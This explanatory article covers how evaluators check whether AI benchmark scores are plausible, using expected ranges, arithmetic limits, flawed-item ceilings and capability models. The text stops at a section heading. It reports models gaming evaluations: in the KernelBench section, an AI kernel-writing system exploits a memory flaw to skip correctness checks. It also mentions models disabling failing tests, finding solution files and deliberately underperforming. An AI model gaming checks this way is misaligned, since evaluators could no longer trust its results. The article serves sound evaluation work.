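# Plausibility screening of AI evaluation scores

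## What it means to check whether an AI score is plausible

Plausibility screening means checking an AI evaluation score against independent expectations of the model before relying on the score. The score usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks used to measure what a model can do, and is often a single number, such as 70% of questions correct. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model. Organisations increasingly use automated benchmarks to help decide which AI systems to buy and deploy, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, an article on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

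Producing a model's published score takes a good deal of software, and a fault in that software can raise or lower the score without being apparent from the number. Evaluators can catch some of these faults because they usually have some idea what score to expect. They may know how the model's predecessor did, what its developer reports, or how it does on similar tests. When a score is far from what they expected, either the measurement or the expectation is wrong, and it is worth finding out which before anyone acts on the score. Researchers also call this a sanity check. Reiter's *Do a sanity check on your experiments* recommends spending an hour or two looking through test data, model outputs and evaluation results for anything strange.

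### From one answer to a published score

Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 chemistry questions. One question, or item, asks how many grams of sodium chloride are in 250 millilitres of a 0.4-molar solution. The benchmark's answer key gives the correct answer as 5.84. A program called the harness puts the item in a prompt with some instructions, such as to write the final number alone on the last line. The harness then sends the prompt to the model and collects the response. If the evaluator is testing an agent, there is also a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control loop that let a language model take several actions before it answers. In this example, the scaffold might offer a calculator.

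A person, a program or another language model then grades the answer, deciding whether it counts as correct. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the published method of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, uses a text-matching pattern to extract multiple-choice answers and also uses a language model as an "equality checker". Finally, the harness averages the marks over all items.

Some headline scores are time horizons rather than percentages. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This score depends on the human timings as well as the grading. If the timings are too long, the horizon will be too long too, even if the grader makes no mistakes.

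Each step can distort the result in either direction:

| Step | A fault that raises the score | A fault that lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The question and its answer were in the model's training data | The answer key has 58.4 where it should have 5.84 |
| Prompt | The evaluator tuned the wording on the same items that make up the reported score | The instructions leave the unit open, and the model answers in milligrams |
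| Harness | The answer key sits in a folder that the model can open | A length limit cuts the response off before its last line |
| Model | The provider serves a stronger version than the one named in the results | The provider serves a compressed version that performs worse |
| Scaffold | A search tool lets the model look up the published solutions | The calculator returns an error on every call |
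| Grader | Any response with "5.84" somewhere in it passes, even one that lists five candidate answers | "5.84 g" fails because the key holds only "5.84" |
| Average | The harness drops the items on which the run crashed, and these were mostly hard ones | The harness counts items that it never sent as wrong answers |

An artefact is the part of a score that comes from the test, its software or its grading rather than from the ability being measured. Most of the faults in the table have counterparts in real evaluations. *Best Practice*, guidance published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns of models that search for benchmark answers online, disable failing tests or find solution files in the test environment. It also warns of formatting errors and refusals, which lower scores.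 The Network counts tuning prompts on the items used for the final score among the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, that penalised agents for tasks they had solved.

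The overall frequency of such faults is harder to establish. In the one small count at hand, Reiter and his colleagues tried to reproduce experiments from five papers on language technology and found code bugs, reporting errors or similar problems in all five.

### The four steps

An evaluator who screens a score states an expected range, compares the score with it, flags any misfit and then looks for the explanation.

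The expected range is the interval in which a score should fall if the model and the evaluation behave as believed. Suppose a model's developer reports 70% on the full chemistry benchmark, and an outside evaluator plans a first run on 200 items drawn at random. She allows for luck in the draw and for a slightly different prompt, and writes down 62 to 78%. She does this before the run because people who set a range afterwards tend to widen it to include the result. Writing down a dated range is a modest form of preregistration, in which researchers settle their objectives and methods before they collect data. The Network regards preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations generally.

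The run gives 41%, and a quick comparison shows that this is below the expected range, so the evaluator flags it. A flag means that a score or pattern falls outside expectations and needs explaining, but it doesn't establish that there is an error. The evaluator opens the responses and sees that 80 of the 200 stop in mid-calculation because the harness set too short a length limit. Of the 120 complete responses, 82 are correct, which is 68% and inside the range. She raises the limit and reruns the 80 items, and the model gets 56 of them right, bringing the total to 138 out of 200, or 69%. The short limit is a satisfying explanation because it accounts for the whole gap and raising it closes the gap.

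If the run had given 93%, she would have searched for leaked answers. If she found none, and the model did just as well on newly written items, she could sensibly conclude that the model had improved and the range was out of date.

Two cases from Reiter illustrate the difference between the third and fourth steps. In the first, a student showed him a simple model with 100% accuracy on a difficult task. Reiter told the student that the cause was probably contamination, meaning that the model had access to the test items or their answers during training or testing. He flagged the score and gave a likely explanation, but he does not report that anyone confirmed it. In the second, he and his colleagues were surprised that two systems had identical scores, investigated, and found a bug in the software that prepared the outputs for evaluation.

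A plausibility check does not flag a score inside the expected range, but the evaluation behind that score may still have faults. For example, a lenient grader can raise the score by about as much as a short length limit lowers it.

### Validation, reliability and sampling error

The plausibility of a score is easily confused with several other questions, including whether the benchmark measures what its publisher claims. Specialists call this property construct validity. Gathering evidence for it is called instrument validation, and it concerns the benchmark itself, whichever model takes the test. Suppose the publisher of the chemistry benchmark advertises it as a measure of fitness for laboratory work, but all 2,000 items are calculations and none involves a spill or a failed reaction. If a model scores 70%, as everyone expected, and the grader makes no mistakes, the score is entirely plausible,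 but it doesn't support any claim about laboratory work.

An evaluation is reliable if repeating it gives about the same score. The faulty run above would probably have met that standard. With the length limit in place, three repeats might give 41, 42 and 41%, which are consistent but wrong. Real scores are often less steady. The Network points out that a model's outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from its choice of words, because of the way providers process requests in batches. The Princeton University researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that the same agent frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. (By "reliability" they mean a quality of the agent, which also covers its robustness, its ability to predict its own failures and the harm those failures do.)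 A score just outside its range therefore calls for a second run before any attempt to explain it.

Sampling error is the variation in a score that comes from which items the evaluator happened to draw. For a model with true accuracy *p* on a random draw of *n* items, the standard error is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 200, this is about 3.2 percentage points, so 95% of such runs should score within about six points of 70%. Sampling error alone could therefore explain a score of 66%, but it can't plausibly explain 41%, which is about nine standard errors below 70%.

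If the evaluator runs all 2,000 items, as the developer did, the choice of items no longer contributes to the difference between the two scores. The only chance variation left comes from randomness in the model's responses. According to the Princeton University comment, the NIST draft treats these as two sources of variation that add up. An evaluator who confuses them will set the range too wide and miss real faults. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST statisticians applied a more elaborate family of statistical models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it quantified the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

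### A precedent in health records

People who work with medical data made plausibility a formal category of check well before AI evaluators had much use for it. In 2016 Kahn and colleagues proposed a framework for judging the quality of electronic health records by their conformance, completeness and plausibility. Conformance concerns whether values have the right form, such as digits in a field for a US zip code. Completeness concerns missing values. Plausibility concerns whether a value could be true given the rest of the record. The review *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments* gives the example that a patient's date of birth must precede the date of treatment. Another review, *Challenges for Data Quality in the Clinical Data Life Cycle*, counted 72 references that mention plausibility, which made it the second most frequent indicator of quality.

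AI scores need such checks for almost the same reason. *Applying an Electronic Health Records Data Quality Framework Across Service Sectors*, a study of juvenile-justice data, explains that administrative records are typically the only documentation of what they contain. There is no gold standard to compare them with, so Kahn and colleagues suggest testing the data against other data in the same database. There is no separate record of a model's true ability either, so an evaluator can only check whether a score agrees with other evidence.

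The analogy stops being useful for deciding what to do with values that look implausible. *Reusing routine electronic health record data for nationwide COVID-19 surveillance* describes a project on nursing-home records in which the researchers deleted duplicates and non-plausible values to obtain clean datasets. That can be reasonable when a database holds many records and a few values are impossible. A surprising benchmark score is usually only improbable, and it may be the only one of its kind. An evaluator who discarded such scores would lose the results that reveal a change in what models can do.

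### What official guidance asks

The Network, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, wrote its guidance for third-party evaluators. It advises them to start with small runs on subsets of the data and confirm that results are "broadly in the expected range" before committing significant computing power. It also advises them to alternate between small debugging runs and larger validation runs until they trust the set-up. They should then check that their results are broadly consistent with the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations, and investigate substantial discrepancies. The Network recommends this comparison because a provider, or the evaluator's own server, may run the model in a degraded state that is hard to detect from aggregate results alone.

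The document outlines all four steps of screening but gives almost no detail on the first. The Network does not explain how to set the range or how large a discrepancy must be to count as substantial. It places the interpretation of results and agent evaluations outside the document's scope, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agent evaluations.

Small samples also limit what this check can detect. The Network wants evaluators to compare their scores with the developer's on what it calls the exploratory set, which it suggests might hold two to five items. A model with a true accuracy of 70% will get at least two out of five right 97% of the time, so only a result of zero or one would look odd. But a badly degraded model with a true accuracy of 41% would also pass about 68% of the time. Five items can reveal a total breakdown, such as a grader that rejects everything, but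 evaluators need a run closer to the 200 items above to notice anything subtler. Even then, agreement with the developer is weaker evidence than it appears, because a benchmark that has leaked into the training data will inflate both scores equally.

The Network built on NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which NIST released as a draft on 30 January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not seem to have published a final version. The Network's July document still links to the initial draft, and in November NIST opened comments on a different draft, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The Network's guidance and NIST's are not independent. NIST (2026) describes a December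 2025 meeting with Network members, where the preliminary consensus reflected many of NIST's own efforts, including the AI 800-2 draft.

AI 800-2 goes further than the Network's document mainly in its guidance on what to do after a run, and one of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results. Smith reports that it recommends giving scores with confidence intervals or standard errors rather than alone, and that it singles out whether to allow internet access during a test as an especially consequential decision, because access can lead to contamination. The Princeton University comment mentions a practice on debugging and common bugs, and others that encourage evaluators to consider publishing item-level results and to release transcripts, the full records of what a model received, wrote and did. Reported uncertainty helps the next evaluator decide how wide the expected range of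 scores should be. If a score falls outside that range, people outside the original team can use item-level results and transcripts to look for the cause.

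## Checks against arithmetic and hard limits

An evaluator can screen some scores without knowing anything about the model. Guessing sets a floor for a multiple-choice score, and the number of items determines which percentages are possible. Faulty items, chip speed or a cap on response length can set a ceiling. She can work out most of these limits from the test and its settings before the run. If a score breaks one of them, she should flag it even if it is close to what she expected.

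### Scores below chance

A model that guesses at random on a benchmark of 198 four-option questions will get 198 × 0.25 = 49.5 right on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far such scores typically stray from the average, is √(198 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 6.1. A score of 30 is therefore 3.2 standard deviations below the average, and random guessing produces a score that low less than once in a thousand runs. An evaluator who sees a 30 should suspect that something other than a lack of knowledge caused it.

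The answer key may be wrong. Suppose someone shifted it by one place, so that it has B wherever the answer is A, C wherever the answer is B, and so on. The harness then marks every correct answer wrong and gives credit only for mistakes that match the shifted letter. A model that answers 108 of 198 questions correctly makes 90 mistakes, and if these fall evenly on the three wrong options, 30 of them match the key. A score of 30 could therefore come from a model with a true accuracy of 55%. Better models would score lower, and a perfect one would get zero. A randomly scrambled key would instead pull every model's score towards 49.5, the level expected by chance, so a test for scores below chance would miss it.

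Another possible cause is a parsing fault, in which the harness fails to extract the answer from the model's response. If a model is right 75% of the time but the harness extracts an answer from only 40 of its 198 responses, it will find about 30 correct answers and count the 158 unread responses as wrong. The evaluator can distinguish this from a shifted key by counting how many responses yielded a letter. If only 40 did, the right comparison is between the 30 correct answers and the 10 expected from guessing on 40 questions, which puts the model far above chance.

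The calculation also assumes that the guesses vary. A badly written parser might read the first capital "A" in every response as the model's choice, even when it is just the first word of a sentence. The score would then equal the number of questions whose answer is A, which could easily be 30 if the key is uneven. Finally, a model may recognise the right answers and deliberately avoid them, since doing reliably worse than chance takes some knowledge.

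This check only works where guessing has a reasonable chance of success. The chemistry benchmark described earlier has numerical answers, so a guesser would score about zero, and no score can be lower than zero.

### Scores that no run could produce

A percentage of correct answers is a whole number of answers divided by the number of items, so some percentages are impossible. On a test of 200 chemistry items, each item is worth half a percentage point, so a report of 69.3% must contain a mistake.

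*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) uses the same reasoning to check published results in psychology. GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. In the paper's example, 28 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reported average is 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers gives 5.19.

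Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent articles and found 71 that they could test in this way. Of these, 36 had at least one average that seemed impossible. They asked for the data behind 21 articles, received nine datasets, and confirmed at least one reporting error in each.

Now suppose a developer reports 84.6% on the test with 198 questions. Multiplying 198 by 0.846 gives 167.5, and neither of the nearest whole numbers works, because 167 correct answers give 84.3% and 168 give 84.8%. But developers often run a test several times and publish the average, which makes more values possible:

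| What the developer averaged | Number of marks | Nearest possible results | Is 84.6% possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 198 | 167 (84.3%) or 168 (84.8%) | No |
| Two runs | 396 | 335 (84.6%) | Yes |
| Three runs | 594 | 502 (84.5%) or 503 (84.7%) | No |
| Four runs | 792 | 670 (84.6%) | Yes |
| One run, with three items missing | 195 | 165 (84.6%) | Yes |

The last row is the worrying one. If the developer claims a single run on all 198 questions, a score of 84.6% might mean that the harness dropped three of them without warning. It might also be a misprint, or an average that the developer did not describe. The arithmetic shows that the score and its description don't match, but not which of them is wrong.

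*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, recounts a similar dispute in psychology. A critic applied GRIM to a study of men's responses to body odour and found several averages that looked impossible. The study's authors replied that each participant's value was itself an average of two or three ratings. Multiplying the critic's sample size by the number of ratings per participant made some of the averages possible. Averaging a benchmark score over repeated runs likewise makes more values possible.

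GRIM does not apply to a score that includes partial credit or that averages subjects of different sizes with equal weight. It also catches a smaller share of errors as the number of marks grows. A single run on 198 items can produce only 199 of the 1,001 one-decimal percentages from 0 to 100, so the check would catch about 80% of random misprints. It would catch about 21% with four runs, and practically none with 1,000 marks or more. It would also catch practically none if the developer had rounded a score on 198 items to a whole percentage.

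The preprint also describes an extension called GRIMMER, which tests whether a reported standard deviation is possible. A simpler check works for benchmarks with right-or-wrong items, because the score and the number of items determine the usual standard error, by the formula given earlier for sampling error. A score of 84.3% on 198 items has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. A developer who reports 0.9 points for a single run has either made a mistake or used a different method.

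### Ceilings from faulty items

If a benchmark contains items that even a correct answer fails, a perfect model can't score 100%. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, is a well-documented case. Each problem comes from a report of a fault or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the old code, then edits the code. The model passes if the edited code passes hidden tests.

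OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems. The percentages that OpenAI gives for each type of flaw work out as follows:

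- 49 problems had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details of implementation.
- 26 had tests that were too wide and checked for features that the problem description did not mention.
- 7 had other flaws.

In one problem with a narrow test, the test file imports a function called "get_annotation". The description does not mention this name, so a correct solution that uses a different name will fail.

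If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, and a perfect model passed all the others, the highest possible score would be (500 − 82)/500 = 83.6%. The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to the problems the auditors examined. They chose problems that a strong model often failed, and flaws are much more common among those. The other 362 are at least passable, because o3 passed them consistently. Applying the 59.4% to the whole benchmark would give a ceiling of 40.6%, which is too low.

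A model can exceed the 83.6% ceiling. OpenAI describes the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model can pass some of them by guessing what the tests require or recalling it from training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, but does not say whether these are among the 82. If all 31 are, the ceiling rises to at least 449 out of 500, or 89.8%.

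The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. (Neither figure is possible for a single run on 500 problems, each worth 0.2 points, so they are presumably averages over several runs or results on part of the benchmark.) The best score was only 2.7 points below the ceiling, which helps to explain why progress had slowed. Evaluators can also use the ceiling to screen newer and higher scores. A model that scores 90% has solved 450 problems, including at least 32 of the 82 flawed ones, and the evaluator should look at how it passed those.

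Memory is a likely explanation. In one case GPT-5.2 needed to add an "edit_only" parameter, which the description did not require. The model's written reasoning shows it knew about this parameter from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, to see what they remembered. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which it has since audited as well.

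### Physical limits

Some benchmarks measure how fast a program runs, and the hardware limits that speed. KernelBench has 250 tasks in which a model must rewrite a calculation as a CUDA kernel, a small program that runs on an Nvidia graphics chip. The original calculation uses PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. The kernel must give the same result as the original, and it scores higher the faster it runs.

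*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, explains how to calculate the shortest possible time for a task. For example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. The chip must also move about 96 megabytes of data at 3.35 terabytes per second, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. It can do both at once, so the limit is the larger figure, and a kernel that appears to finish faster can't be doing all the work. The Lab adds that real kernels rarely get close to this limit, so even a time just above it is suspicious.

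Speed-ups are harder to judge than times. If PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds for this multiplication, no kernel can be more than about 1.4 times as fast. A claimed speed-up of 50 times would mean a time of 0.004 milliseconds, far below the limit. But for other tasks the PyTorch version may be so inefficient that a large speed-up could be genuine. An evaluator should therefore convert the speed-up into a time before comparing it with the limit.

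In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI published *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), which described a system that used language models to write kernels and improve them over many rounds. The paper reported that the system's kernels at least matched PyTorch's speed on 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks, and were at least 50 times as fast on some operations.

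Other people tried to verify the speed-ups and failed. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the website Hackster, quotes a statement that Sakana issued within four days. The company said that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The Stanford lab lists a trick that fits this description. A kernel does nothing, but the evaluation software reads its output from the same memory where the reference program has just left the right answer, so the kernel passes the check and appears extremely fast.

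Later that year, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that a newer version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. When they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some of the cheating kernels had apparent speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Four kernels at 80 times would add about 1.6 to an average over 200 tasks but would hardly change the median, so a plausible median is little evidence that the largest speed-ups are real.

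A kernel can also beat a calculated limit even when the measurement is correct, if the right answer can be found with less work. The Stanford lab mentions tasks that require the mean of a softmax, a function whose outputs always add up to one. The mean therefore depends only on the number of outputs, and a kernel can return it without reading the input. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, removed 43 tasks from its own version of KernelBench because of this and similar problems. In such a case, the kernel's answer and time would both be correct, but the task is a poor test of skill at writing kernels.

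### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

A limit on response length can also make an item impossible. This became the subject of a public dispute in June 2025, after Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers tested these models on four kinds of puzzle, making each one gradually larger. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero, and the researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

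One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, the shortest solution has 2^*N* − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) for each puzzle.

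Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the larger puzzles did not fit within this limit. He estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, which gives the following lengths for the final list alone:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Share of the 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
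| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model could list the solution for 13 or more disks, so failures on those puzzles don't measure reasoning ability. The limit may also matter for 12 disks, because the prompt told the models to include complete lists in their reasoning and two such lists would not fit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

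However, most models had already collapsed before nine disks. The first version of Lawsen's comment seemed to explain this too, because it assumed that the models rewrote the whole list after every move, which would use up the limit at around seven disks. Others pointed out that the models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. He now accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. This is a warning to anyone who explains a bad score with a hard limit, because a wrong assumption about what the model writes put the limit almost exactly where the scores fell.

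In his revised explanation, Lawsen argues that the models choose to stop early. He cites a replication attempt in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models make mistakes long before the end. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically comes around move 40 of 255. A model that had only stopped early would normally leave a short list of legal moves, so these mistakes are good evidence that early stopping is not the main cause.

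The two sides also disagree about what the puzzle should measure. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. The models did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could state the method, which is widely known. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether models can carry out a method step by step. They found that the collapse came at about the same point even when they put the method in the prompt, which is compatible with Lawsen's result.

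Some of the figures in this dispute also fail the GRIM test. Shojaee and colleagues say they analysed 25 samples for each model and puzzle size, so every accuracy should be a multiple of 4%. But in a comparison of settings for DeepSeek-R1, they report accuracies of 18.2% and 44.1%. The 18.2% could be 4 out of 22, if they discarded three responses in the wrong format. The 44.1% needs at least 34 samples, since 15/34 is the fraction with the smallest denominator that rounds to it. They probably used a different number of samples for this comparison, and the mismatch doesn't affect their main argument.

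The other disputed puzzle was River Crossing. Actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The study included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. Lawsen pointed out that these have no solution, which mathematicians already knew. The models scored zero on them, and any higher score would have meant that the grader was broken.

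The researchers could easily have found this out beforehand. With six pairs, there are 12 people and a boat, each on one of two banks, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 possible positions. An ordinary computer can search them all almost instantly. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They note that most of the models already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists and takes only 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong at about the fourth crossing.

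## Working out what score to expect

A score of 85% on 200 items breaks no hard limit, but whether it is plausible depends on the model. An evaluator can base her expectation on the developer's figure, earlier models, the trend over time, human results, forecasts, or the model's scores on other benchmarks. All of these rest on assumptions that sometimes fail. One advantage of predicting from other benchmarks is that researchers have measured how large the errors usually are, which an evaluator needs to know before she can set a range of expected scores.

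### Developers' figures and earlier models

The developer's own score is the obvious starting point because it comes from the same model and benchmark. It is a good guide only if the evaluator also uses the same settings and software. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites earlier findings that a score can move by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts, and by more than 5 points between harnesses. An evaluator who allowed only two points either side of the developer's score would therefore flag many sound runs.

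The developer's figure may also be too high, because developers choose which results to publish and can train a model with particular benchmarks in mind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this by estimating each model's capability twice, once from nine recent benchmarks on which at least one large developer had published a score and once from ten on which none had. The first estimate was higher by 0.12 units on the paper's scale, which is less than three months of progress at the rate it measured. Random divisions of the benchmarks gave a difference that large about one time in five. So there is no good evidence of general inflation, although a developer could still have inflated a particular score.

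If the developer has published nothing, the evaluator might use the predecessor's score as a minimum, though newer models are not always more capable. OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, in December 2024 and GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, in February 2025. Ho and colleagues put o1's capability at 2.28 and GPT-4.5's at 2.09.

Models with a similar pattern of scores may be a better guide to a model's expected score than models from the same developer. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted models' scores without data from the same developer's other models, and the errors did not grow significantly, though one of their two tests came close to significance. The errors did grow when they instead removed models with very similar patterns of scores, regardless of developer.

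### Trends, human results and forecasts

An evaluator who extrapolates a trend assumes progress will continue at the same rate. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 capability units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year. Reasoning models were the likely cause, since only they advanced the frontier after that date.

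In the full data, the rate rises from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in about April 2024. Extrapolating at the old rate for a year from then would therefore have given a prediction 0.34 units too low, an error of more than half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Trends are least accurate when models are improving in a new way, which is also when an evaluator most needs to know whether a high score is real. These trends also describe the best models at each date, so they are little help in predicting the score of a small, cheap model. Evaluators still use them, as METR did when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol.

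Human results are a weaker basis, because questions that are hard for people may not be hard for models. GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of difficult science questions, which their writers labelled by difficulty. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, finds only a weak relationship between these labels and difficulties estimated from the results of 22 language models. NIST adds that the labels may not be accurate for people either. So if experts score 65% on a benchmark, an evaluator can't conclude that a model of any particular strength should score about the same.

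Forecasters can combine all this evidence with their own judgement, but they have often been wrong about AI. Their forecasts are most useful when no model has taken the benchmark yet, because there are no scores to extrapolate from. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) explores whether a written description of such a benchmark is enough to predict a model's score without running the model.

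### Capability, difficulty and slope

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically.) Some of this agreement is trivial because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks with results from a long period will correlate with nearly anything.

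If benchmarks mostly rank models in the same order, a single number for each model may be enough to predict its scores. Ho and colleagues turned this idea into a formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. More capable models score higher, along an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0% and 100%. The slope, *a*, determines how quickly the score rises with capability. It is large for a benchmark whose items are all about equally hard, because a model that can do one of them can do most of them. Testing specialists use nearly the same formula, called item response theory, to compare students who took different exams, but Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

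Nobody can measure *C*, *D* or *a* directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together from 1,324 published scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They began with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A program then adjusted these values to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the formula's scores and the published ones. A small penalty on large values kept the estimates from becoming extreme. The method works even if two models were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

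Different sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes can predict the same scores. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. That left 253 numbers to estimate (179 capabilities, 37 difficulties and 37 slopes).

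The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same formula with newer data and a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version also uses Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each capability and difficulty rather than one best estimate. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

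| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A ten-point rise in capability adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. An error of a few points in a model's estimated capability therefore causes a much larger error in the predicted score on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML.

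Estimates for new benchmarks need extra caution. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near zero on them and the data come from the flat part of the curve. If the difficulty estimate is too high, the expected score will be too low, and a genuinely good result will look suspicious.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator plans to test a model with a capability of 155 on the ECI scale. She has chosen a maths benchmark with several thousand items, a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) GPT-5, which has a capability of 150, should get about half the items right. For the new model, *a*(*C* − *D*) is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the expected score is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.622, or about 62%.

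To turn this into a range, she needs to know how far the real score might fall from 62% for ordinary reasons. She assumes that the errors in predictions of this kind have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. She also plans to run only 200 items drawn at random, which adds a sampling error of √(0.62 × 0.38/200), or 3.4 points. The two errors have separate causes, so she combines them as √(6² + 3.4²) = 6.9 points. About 95% of scores should fall within 1.96 × 6.9 points of 62%, so the expected range is 49 to 76%.

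The model scores 85%, which is about 23 points, or 3.3 standard deviations, above the prediction, so the evaluator flags it. If the prediction errors were normally distributed, an error at least that large in either direction would happen about once in a thousand runs.

A longer run would hardly narrow the range. With 2,000 items, the sampling error falls to 1.1 points, but the combined error falls only to 6.1. Running the entire benchmark would eliminate the sampling error but would still leave an error of 6 points.

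Most of the expected range therefore depends on the assumed prediction error of 6 percentage points. Near a score of 62%, one capability point corresponds to about 2.4 percentage points on this benchmark, so the error is equivalent to an uncertainty of about 2.5 capability points.

### How accurate such predictions have been

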